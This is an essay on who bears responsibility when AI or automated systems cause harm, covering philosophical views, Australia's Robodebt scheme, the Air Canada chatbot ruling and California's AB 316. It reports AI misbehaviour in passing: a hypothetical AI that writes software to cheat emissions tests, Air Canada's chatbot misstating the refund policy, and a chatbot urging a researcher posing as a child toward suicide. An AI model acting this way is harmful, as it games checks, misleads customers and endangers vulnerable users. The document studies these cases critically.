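# Blaming AI and the responsibility of those who deploy it

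## What it means to say that an AI did the harm

Hospitals, banks, welfare agencies and armies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. When one of these systems does harm, people often say that the AI did it, for example that an algorithm refused a loan or a chatbot gave false advice. AI framing means describing a harm this way. Critics say it takes responsibility off the organisation that chose to use the system. Others answer that some systems act independently enough for the description to be true, and both views could be right.

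In an invented case, a hospital buys a triage program, which sorts emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. A man comes in at night with a sore jaw and an upset stomach. The program puts him in the least urgent category, the nurse on duty follows that ranking, and he dies of a heart attack in the waiting room. The next day's headline is that an AI sent a dying man to the back of the queue.

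The headline could have named several others. The company that built the program is its developer. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that chooses to use an AI system for its own purposes. One company can be both, as when it builds a chatbot and offers it to its own customers. The nurse is the operator, the individual who works with the system or supervises it when the harm happens. The headline could also have named the regulator that allowed the program onto the market, or the program itself.

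### Cause, blame and liability

The word "responsible" can describe different relations to the man's death. The least demanding is causal responsibility, which applies to anything that helped cause the death. Both the program and the motorway accident that filled the emergency department that night are causally responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) point out in *AI, agency and responsibility* that an alarm clock can be causally responsible for alerting someone, but nobody seriously praises the clock for ringing or holds it liable for staying silent.

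To be morally responsible for something is to deserve praise or blame for it. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA, gives the usual account, which requires that a person controlled the action that caused the harm and was in a position to know what they were doing. The hospital case doesn't fit this account neatly. The nurse decided where the man sat, but could not know how the program weighed a sore jaw. The managers who signed the contract were asleep when he came in, but they controlled whether anyone tested the program on past patients' records before it went into use, and they could have known what such a test would show.

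Legal responsibility, or liability, determines who must pay compensation or be punished. It typically involves fault, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in dividing it into conditions: the act caused the harm; the agent was at fault, because the act intentionally or negligently made harm inappropriately likely; and the harm was of the kind the act made likely. A hospital that relies on an untested triage program makes missed heart attacks more likely, and the harm here was a missed heart attack. If the screen had instead fallen on the patient, the hospital would have been just as careless in not testing the program, but that carelessness would have been irrelevant to its liability for the injury.

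Courts can make someone pay for a harm on several grounds. A person or organisation is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take the care that a reasonable person or organisation would have taken. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Under product liability, a manufacturer or seller must pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, and many legal systems don't require proof of carelessness. The man's family might therefore sue the hospital both for failing to test the program and for the nurse's mistake, and sue the developer for a defective product.

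Strict liability does not require fault. Goetze recalls that the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum proposed it for software developers in the 1990s, modeled on the liability of firms that make hazardous materials. The philosopher List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, would impose it on whoever owns or runs an AI system that cannot bear responsibility itself. Someone may have to pay under such a rule without having done anything blameworthy, so a court's award does not show that they are morally to blame.

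### Three claims inside one complaint

People who object to the headline usually say something like "that lets the hospital off". This complaint conflates claims that need different kinds of support.

One claim is that readers who see the headline "AI sends dying man to back of queue" blame the hospital less than they otherwise would. Only evidence about how people assign blame can settle this. The claim might be false, since some readers may think worse of a hospital for leaving triage to a machine.

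Another is the moral claim that it is wrong for blame to move away from the hospital. That is often true, but not always. If the developer had falsified its test results and the hospital had run every check that a careful buyer runs, there would be good reason to blame the developer instead.

The remaining claim, that nobody should name the AI at all, is the weakest. Naming the program is accurate, because it did contribute to the death. It is also useful, because if the program scores a sore jaw too low, it will do so in every hospital that runs the same version, and an incident report that mentions only the nurse will lead the hospital to retrain one nurse. List cites a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", a recorder like the one in an aircraft, which would let investigators reconstruct what happened inside a system before an accident. An investigator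 who used one would discuss the program at length, partly to find out which people could have corrected it. A person can object to the headline and still consistently want the program's name and version number in the first line of the report.

### The tool view

On the tool view, an AI system is an instrument, and responsibility for what it does always lies with people and organisations. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson gave an early and careful version of this view in *Computer systems* (Johnson, 2006). She starts from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent's internal mental states, including an intention to act, cause an outward movement that affects someone it can help or harm. Johnson argues that computers have internal states that cause outward effects on people, but that these are not mental states and do not include an intention arising from the system's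 own freedom. Neural networks can be unpredictable even to their programmers, which some people see as a kind of freedom. Johnson replies that there is no way to know whether this unpredictability is like human unpredictability in the respect that matters.

Johnson holds that every use of a machine joins a designer, an artefact and a user, and that all three are open to moral assessment, so the machine is not morally neutral. The main example is a landmine that kills a child years after the war in which soldiers laid it. The mine goes off with no human help, and neither its designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child. Yet their intentions explain why it was in the field and why it exploded under a child's weight. Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns as it goes, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly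 how it works. For Johnson, their ignorance does not change the analysis, and it means that they are "engaging in risky behavior". By this reasoning, a hospital that says it could not have known what its triage program would do is admitting that it took a risk with its patients.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that nobody should describe robots as persons or give them legal or moral responsibility, because people own them and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. She also argues that humanising robots encourages individuals and institutions to make poor decisions about who is responsible. This second claim is partly a prediction about human behaviour, which experiments can test.

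Johnson and Verdicchio's discussion of the Volkswagen emissions fraud gives what I think is the best reason for the tool view, the one that holds even if we are unsure whether machines have minds.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen diesel cars sold in the United States contained software that detected emissions tests. The software cut emissions during the test and let them rise to as much as 40 times the legal limit on the road. As far as Johnson and Verdicchio know, nobody suggested that the software was responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a future Volkswagen that replaces its engineers with an AI and tells it to pass the test without making the car more expensive. The AI writes much the same cheating software. They argue that holding the AI responsible "would make no sense and do no good". Investigators would turn to the managers who set the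 goal and the engineers who built the AI, and ask whether either group had considered that it might find an illegal solution.

This position rests on the view that responsibility belongs with those who can make bad outcomes less likely, because people who believe they will have to answer for an outcome take more care over it. The argument depends on blame having no useful effect on machines. It does not require proof that a computer could never have intentions, and Johnson and Verdicchio admit that they have no decisive evidence on that point.

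### The actor view

People who hold the actor view think some AI systems are rightly described as agents whose conduct is partly their own. They disagree about how much follows from this.

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders make the most modest claim, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules for those changes. It is a moral agent if it can also do good or evil. It needs no free will or mental states, and it need not be responsible for anything. Their best reason is that finding the source of a harm and judging whether that source deserves blame are separate tasks. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of a good deed, even though the dog treats the search as a game. Likewise, an artificial agent that does harm should be repaired, isolated or deleted,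 but scolding it would be absurd. In this sense, "the AI did it" can be true without settling any question about the hospital's responsibility.

Agency on this account depends on the level of detail at which someone describes the system. A program may seem to adapt when one watches only its behaviour, but turn out to follow fixed rules when one reads its code. A hospital that never looked inside its triage program would then have more reason to call it an agent than the developer who wrote it would. This is tolerable if calling a program an agent doesn't imply blame, but if it does, the account is a poor basis for dividing blame.

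List goes further by comparing AI systems to companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the disaster. List proposes treating the company itself as responsible, in addition to its staff. Social scientists cannot explain what firms do without ascribing goals and decisions to them, and List takes this as a provisional reason to think that firms really are agents. By the same reasoning, sufficiently autonomous AI systems are agents too. Their designers are rather like the parents of an adult, who helped form their child but are not normally responsible for what the child now does.

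In List's scheme, people are still responsible for an AI system's action if they carried it out as a knowing, willing and uncoerced operator, authorised it as an owner, provider or regulator, or designed the system. In the invented case, the nurse, the hospital, the regulator and the developer each fill one of these roles. But the man might have died even if they had all been diligent. Their combined responsibility could then be less than a human triage doctor would have had for the same mistake. This would be a responsibility gap, a supposed case in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held fully responsible for it.

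List holds that to bear responsibility, an entity must be able to make judgements of right and wrong and respond to them, must have the information it needs to do so, and must have control over its choice. A machine therefore does not become responsible merely because nobody else is, any more than a hurricane does. Many companies, with their compliance departments and ethics committees, meet all three conditions, but List judged that existing AI systems did not. Current language models can offer reasons and revise an answer when someone objects, so they seem closer to meeting the first condition than earlier systems did, but producing moral reasons does not prove that they act on them.

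List's proposal is stricter on deployers than the phrase "AI responsibility" suggests. It would have regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet these conditions or if legal representatives take on full responsibility, backed by assets or insurance. Without such a rule, List argues, organisations could hand risky decisions to a machine and escape liability because "the algorithm did it". A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check quality. It adds that transferring liability fills a gap only where there is already an independent case for holding the group responsible.

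Neither view excuses a careless deployer, such as a hospital that never tested its program. The two views differ when everyone took proper care. Johnson would still ask whether using a system that nobody fully understood was a risk for which its users must answer. List thinks some responsibility may be left over, but also denies that unpredictability alone excuses manufacturers and operators. Goetze proposes a response without requiring a judgement about the machine. Developers and deployers should take responsibility as a parent does for a child's behaviour, by explaining what happened, apologising and putting it right, even where they were not clearly to blame.

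### How blame misses the deployer

Blame can shift from the deployer to the machine. An organisation that hands a decision to a technical process, and presents the process as the decider, is doing what some philosophers call agency laundering. According to Goetze, this works so well in practice because people have less recourse against a computer. When a bank officer refuses someone a loan, that person can ask for reasons, dispute them and complain to a supervisor, but if a computer refuses it, they may get no reasons and may not know where to complain. A 1979 IBM presentation contained the warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and should therefore never make management decisions.

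Blame can also shift down to the operator. Madeleine Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over a "moral crumple zone". The hospital might announce that its program only advises and that the nurse should have overruled it. If the hospital had given one nurse forty patients and required staff to give written reasons for departing from the program's ranking, that announcement would protect the hospital as effectively as a story about a rogue algorithm. At Volkswagen, blame shifted down without anyone accusing a machine. Top managers said that the engineers had decided on the cheating software, but the managers had set the targets, and Johnson and Verdicchio point to a company culture in which engineers were afraid to report that they could not meet them.

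Four questions help to locate the deployer in a real incident:

- Who chose to use the system? In the invented case it was the hospital, whatever the program did afterwards.
- Who could have foreseen the harm and prevented it? The developer could have tested for unusual symptoms, and the hospital could have tried the program on old records. The nurse might have caught this one error, given enough time and the authority to overrule the ranking.
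- Whom did people blame? The headline blamed the program, and the hospital's announcement might blame the nurse.
- Who paid, or took a punishment? The hospital's insurer might compensate the family while the nurse loses a licence to practise and the managers keep their jobs.

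## Australia's automated welfare debts

From about July 2015 to November 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments that it believed people should not have received. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026) put the unlawfully claimed debts at A$1.763 billion at least, from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The Department of Human Services designed and ran the process, so the government was both developer and deployer. The process relied on a simple calculation, and its designers should have expected the results.

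### How an average became a debt

Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Human Services, while the tax office held a separate figure for their annual income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme combined the two. The system spread the annual figure evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported for each. If the averaged figure was higher, the department presumed that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to prove otherwise. If they could not, or did not reply, it demanded the money back.

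Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights. She claims benefit and truthfully reports that she earned nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefit. Under a simplified rule that reduces the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, when she owes nothing. The average also understates her income by A$1,000 a fortnight in the second half of the year, but she received no benefit then, so the second error does not cancel the first.

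Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The woman could disprove the debt with old payslips or bank statements, if she still had them. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some recipients had to show what they had earned in particular fortnights five or more years earlier. According to Beach, the government could collect the debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

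Under Human Services' older manual process, a compliance officer usually contacted the recipient and looked for information elsewhere, and averaged the recipient's income only as a last resort. The automated scheme left out the officer's search, so recipients had to establish the facts themselves and the department could review far more people. Its proposal projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about A$1 billion.

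### What officials and ministers knew

The legal magazine LSJ traces the scheme's essential features to a Human Services minute of June 2014. Later that year the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its own lawyers about the idea. The lawyers were concerned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required the department to look at actual fortnightly income. The department's policy staff added that a debt calculated from an average might be wrong. Officials therefore had both warnings in writing before the scheme began.

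In February 2015 Human Services put the plan to two ministers, in a document that said it would need a change in the law. One of them was Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister. Morrison signed the document on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a version for Cabinet that said no new law was required. This version did not mention averaging and said the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. Cabinet's budget committee approved it on 25 March.

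The government had several later chances to stop the scheme. By the end of 2016 critics were saying publicly that the averaging was inaccurate and possibly unlawful, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements. In April the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. A tribunal that heard appeals against government decisions rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in many cases. The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process broke social security law.

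In 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) describes "how little interest there seems to have been" in making sure the scheme was legal. It also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. Beach quotes the inquiry's conclusions that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017, and that the Ombudsman's favourable report had rested on deception involving Social Services. Naomi Neilson's *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023) adds that Holmes found the legal teams of both departments "compromised".

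### Who was at fault

Holmes found that Morrison had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". Morrison had read in February that the plan used averaging and needed a change in the law. In March the Cabinet document reversed that legal position without explanation, and Morrison did not ask why. Holmes also found that Alan Tudge, who became Minister for Human Services in 2016, had abused ministerial power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people, including Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

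The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a deputy who had played no part in the first decision took over. In March 2026 the commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 by telling them that the revised plan would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared Morrison and three senior officials, Kathryn Campbell, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because the law does not allow a criminal court to hear key admissions they made during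 the investigation. Both had already retired from the public service.

The two inquiries disagreed most sharply about Morrison, partly because they asked different questions. Holmes asked whether he had done a minister's job, which included making sure that Cabinet knew what it was approving, while the anti-corruption commission asked whether he had been dishonest. The commission accepted his evidence that he had seen no relevant inconsistency between the two documents, and noted that the plan was one of 51 proposals in a single budget submission. It also reasoned that if he had asked, officials would probably have said they now understood better how the plan complied with the law, and that a minister could hardly be at fault for accepting that answer.

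This last argument may be right about dishonesty, but it is a weaker defence of how Morrison did his job. If the minister had asked, officials would have had to explain why they no longer needed the change in the law that they had said they needed a few weeks earlier. The commission thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from going ahead without that change.

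### Who paid

In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and Morrison apologised, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024). The government also promised to repay what it had wrongly collected. A class action led to a further A$112 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in 2021.

The royal commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Some claimants sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had committed misfeasance in public office. To prove this civil wrong, a claimant must show that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million in legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the agreement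 on 23 June 2026.

The New Daily (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. If the government took money from someone for a debt calculated entirely by averaging income, that person can accept A$1,750 without proving further loss. Alternatively, they can seek more through an individual assessment, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The agreement also covers people who developed such an illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

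Press reports put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include all the debts the government cancelled, more than half of which it had never collected. Refunds, compensation and costs come to about A$1.4 billion. The money comes from public funds, and none of the ministers or officials has to contribute to the settlement.

Because the case settled, no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance. Beach expected a trial to depend mainly on what individual public servants had known, which is hard to prove. But Beach thought holding the government liable for their actions would have been "smooth sailing", since they were its employees and were collecting money on its behalf. The claim named five senior posts in the two departments and no minister.

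### Is this agency laundering?

The philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham define agency laundering precisely in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). In their main example, a university department chair wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face its supporters. The chair appoints a committee whose members all want to abolish it too, then tells the supporters that the committee decided. If the chair instead sets up a committee out of a real commitment to shared governance, even knowing how it will probably vote, the chair has only delegated the decision and owes colleagues an explanation only for setting up the committee.

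The definition has five conditions, and all must hold:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions. Human Services and its minister were responsible for assessing debts lawfully.
2. The agent gives a process, or another person or body, a causal part in those decisions. Human Services did this when it replaced the officer's search with an automatic comparison.
3. The agent implies that the process has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. A notice demanding an exact sum, based on tax office records, implies that somebody has good reason to think the recipient owes it.
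4. By doing so, the agent obscures how far it caused the outcome itself.
5. As a result, the agent fails to give an adequate account of something for which it is responsible.

The fourth condition is the hardest to apply here. Recipients got letters about a difference between the tax office's information and the figures the government had used to assess their benefit. This made the difference look like a fact about the recipient, when the department had often created it by averaging. Rubel and colleagues describe something similar at the ride-hailing company Uber, which encouraged drivers to work when it predicted high fares. The extra drivers made those fares less likely, and Uber's chief executive said the market was setting its prices. Both organisations presented the results of their own systems as information about the outside world.

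If the fourth condition is met, so is the fifth. A recipient who asked why they owed money needed to know that the department had assumed their income was steady and that its own advisers had doubted this was lawful. In its letter, the department asked them to explain a discrepancy and disclosed neither fact. So the department laundered its agency in its dealings with recipients.

It is less clear that anyone laundered responsibility in dealing with Cabinet or the Ombudsman, and "deception" is a more accurate word for what happened there. Laundering involves pointing to a process as the source of a decision, but the Cabinet document left the process out. Officials misled colleagues and investigators with false statements about averaging and the law, and a plan for human clerks to do the same averaging could have gone through Cabinet in the same way.

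Both inquiries accepted that two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly believed that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the earlier use of averaging as a last resort. Their sincerity makes the department look less like the scheming chair, but it does not rule out laundering, since Rubel and colleagues allow that an organisation may launder its agency even if it was merely negligent about the harm.

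Rubel and colleagues also describe a school district in Houston, Texas, that dismissed teachers based on scores from a private company's software. The teachers could not check their scores, and the district said that correcting one would mean paying to recalculate them all. Robodebt's method was much easier to check because anyone who knew a person's annual income could reproduce the average. The government could not claim that its system was too complex to predict. Rubel and colleagues think that excuse can itself be a way of laundering agency.

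### The computer as scapegoat

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make it harder to hold anyone accountable in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits them for modern AI. One barrier is blaming the computer, which people can easily do when it takes over a task from a person in a responsible position. Once they have that explanation, Nissenbaum argued, "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because a bullet helps to cause a death but has no intentions.

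Nissenbaum's barrier of "many hands" fits Robodebt better. This is the difficulty of finding who is to blame when many people contributed to a harm and those closest to it did not make the important decisions. Almost everyone involved in Robodebt could point to somebody else who was supposed to have checked. In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's account, Morrison relied on the departments' advice, the budget committee relied on summaries from the finance department, and Wilson initially relied on an assurance from Human Services that there would be no averaging. The Human Services staff developing the scheme failed to involve their own lawyers properly.

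The other two barriers explain less. One is the habit of excusing errors as unavoidable "bugs", but the averaging worked as its designers intended. The other is that software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Here the state owned the system and ended up paying. The victims did not have to rely on product liability, which usually covers physical injury and property damage and would have been little help against a false debt.

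Ministers could also blame welfare recipients instead of the computer. Morrison had promised to be a "welfare cop" and talked about people cheating the system. Holmes found that the government often mentioned innocent mistakes and fraud together. People who accepted that picture saw a debt notice as evidence against the person who received it. This probably protected the government better than blaming the software would have, because the department would have had to fix a faulty computer.

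### Did the name hide anyone?

Robodebt was not AI in the modern sense, because it did not learn from data and a clerk with a calculator could have done its central calculation. The "robo" in the name critics adopted might therefore look like the kind of mistake that critics of AI framing complain about, since it points to a machine rather than to the officials who chose the formula and the ministers who approved it.

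The official names were worse in this respect. Human Services first called the plan the "PAYG Clean Up", after Australia's pay-as-you-go income tax, and then the "Online Compliance Intervention". These names suggest that recipients had failed to comply and that the government was correcting their mistakes. "Robodebt" suggests a debt that no person had properly checked, which was the recipients' central complaint. The name was also short enough for a headline, which helped draw attention to the scheme, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the hardship people reported.

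The name "Robodebt" did not stop anyone from blaming people. The royal commission had it in its title and still traced decisions to particular officials and ministers. Announcing the 2025 settlement in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland called the scheme "illegal and immoral" and blamed the policies of the previous government, though she belonged to the rival party and had every reason to say so. On balance, the name drew attention to the people in charge more than it diverted attention from them. This took time. The scheme ran for almost three years after the criticism of late 2016, and the full evidence about who knew what came from a public inquiry with the power to obtain documents and question witnesses.

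The government had no proper legal basis for any debt that rested on averaging alone, whether a computer or a clerk had calculated it. The name "Robodebt" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that automation made the debts unlawful. Automation did allow the government to pursue hundreds of thousands of people without an officer looking at each case, but having an official approve each notice would not have made those debts lawful unless that official also had to find out what the person had actually earned.

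## Air Canada's chatbot and California's ban on blaming the AI

The judge who approved the Robodebt settlement thought it would have been easy to hold the Australian government liable, because the officials behind the scheme were its employees. When a chatbot misleads a customer, no employee has said anything false, so a company might argue that it isn't liable. Air Canada made a similar argument in a small claims case in British Columbia and lost. Legislative staff in California later cited the case in support of Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which stops defendants from arguing in court that an AI caused the harm by itself.

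### Wrong advice about a bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot's reply, quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), said that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the same website, which said that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

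Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund.

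Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case on written submissions, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they rely on to their cost. Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. Rivers found that it did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
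- The information was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted it.
- The airline had been negligent. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on the information. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- The reliance had caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

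Air Canada had offered little evidence on negligence. It did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no attempt to check the chatbot's answers against the fare policy. Such a check would have taken little effort, since the correct rule was one click away.

Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, calculated as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Based on the figures in the decision, the damages should have been C$670.88, but two C$10 arithmetic errors reduced them by C$20.

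### What the airline argued

The claim the case is famous for, that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", is the tribunal's paraphrase of Air Canada's argument. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Nothing in the decision shows that anyone at Air Canada used the phrase or thought of the chatbot as a person.

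Later accounts soon lost this distinction. A BBC report attributed the phrase to the airline, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reprinted that report as an example of a company trying to blame its AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quoted Rivers's paragraph correctly, but introduced it by saying the airline had tried to argue that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The Air Canada case was the only one either committee cited as an attempt at the defence. The best-known example of a company blaming its AI in court is therefore a tribunal's interpretation of an argument the company barely developed.

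The argument that Air Canada did make is, if anything, weaker. If a call-centre worker had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline would have been vicariously liable, even though the worker was its representative. Treating the chatbot as an employee therefore does not help the airline, and neither does treating it as a web page, because the airline would then have made the statement itself. Rivers took the second view, writing that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot.

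Air Canada would have needed to show that Moffatt was dealing with someone else, as a customer might when buying a ticket from an independent travel agency. But the chatbot was on Air Canada's website, answered questions about the airline's fares, and had no money to compensate anyone.

Employers sometimes avoid vicarious liability by showing that an employee acted outside the scope of the job. The Assembly committee wondered whether owners of a "rogue AI" would make the same argument, which may become a serious question for systems that can take many kinds of action. Air Canada could have tried this argument, but it would not have worked, because answering customers' questions about fares was the chatbot's job.

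The airline's other arguments did not depend on blaming the chatbot. It faulted Moffatt for not following the link, and Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but did not supply a copy, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The case leaves open whether clear terms, or a prominent warning beside the chatbot, would have protected the company.

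Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care and did not hold that a company is liable for every mistake its chatbot makes. A small-claims decision also does not bind higher courts, let alone courts in California. Air Canada, which had chosen to use the chatbot and could have prevented the error, had to pay. The decision does not name the company or person who built the chatbot, and Moffatt did not need to know who it was to win.

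### Whom the California law covers

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California State Assembly, introduced AB 316 in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) is less than a page long and has three subdivisions.

Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence broadly, covering any system, whatever its level of autonomy, that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that affect the physical world or a virtual one. The Assembly committee thought this covered everything from search engines and social media algorithms to the most advanced models. A fixed formula like the one behind Robodebt probably falls outside the definition because it doesn't infer anything. That hardly matters, since a defendant could not plausibly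 claim that a formula had acted autonomously.

Subdivision (b) applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. "Developed" covers the company that built the system, and "used" covers the deployer. The bill Krell introduced contained only those two words, but by late April it also covered anyone who had "modified" the AI. Many companies adapt another firm's model for their own customers. Without the added word, such a company might have argued that it had neither developed the original nor used the result.

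Read literally, "used" also covers an operator, such as the nurse in the invented triage case, and a private person who asks a chatbot to write something defamatory. It covers public bodies too. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reports a warning from the Senate Appropriations Committee that state and local agencies using AI might face more liability and higher insurance costs.

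The subdivision applies to all civil lawsuits, including claims of negligence, defamation and defective products, but not to criminal prosecutions. It applies as soon as the plaintiff alleges that AI caused the harm, so a defendant cannot raise the barred defence even before this is proved.

### The defence it bars and the defences it keeps

Under subdivision (b), it is no defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", and the defendant "may not assert" that it did. Suppose a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's leg, and lightning then strikes the ambulance and burns the pedestrian. The pedestrian was in the ambulance partly because of the driver, but a court may treat the lightning as an independent cause that breaks the chain between the driver's carelessness and the burns. Under the barred defence, a company would have admitted that it deployed the AI but argued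 that the AI's own decision, like the lightning, broke the chain between the company and the injury.

Subdivision (c) lists what a defendant may still present, such as "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". An affirmative defence can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true, for example because the plaintiff sued too late. The wording is a little loose, because the plaintiff must usually prove causation and foreseeability in a negligence case, but it is clearly meant to let the defendant argue that the AI's output did not lead to the injury, or that a reasonable company could not have anticipated it.

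The other item is evidence about the "comparative fault of any other person or entity". Comparative fault divides liability among parties by their share of the blame, so a deployer can try to shift part of the liability to the developer, another company or the person who was hurt. It presumably cannot ask the jury to assign 30 per cent of the fault to the AI, since that would be using the barred defence to avoid part of the liability.

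### Why legislators banned an untested defence

No court seems to have accepted the defence that California banned. The Senate committee reported "no examples of defendants successfully utilizing such defenses". The Assembly committee called it a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California and that would probably have failed. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), which staff prepared for the final vote, described the bill as "largely preemptive". The law firm Baker Botts later called the defence "always legally questionable".

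Supporters wanted to settle the question before anyone spent years litigating it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a group at the University of San Diego that co-sponsored the bill, pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability law as a corner shop. In its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), the institute compared a company that blames its AI to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog who blames the dog. It added that an AI has no insurance or bank account, so a successful defence would leave the victim with nobody to sue and give developers and users less reason to be careful.

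The letter gives one example of AI framing from outside the courts. After a chatbot urged a researcher posing as a child to commit suicide, the researcher complained to the company behind it, Glimpse AI. The company declined to act, calling moderation of such material "censorship" of its AI's "language and thoughts". The institute saw this as a preview of what companies would argue in court. The argument was already a way of avoiding responsibility, and AB 316 would not stop a company from repeating it to a customer or a journalist.

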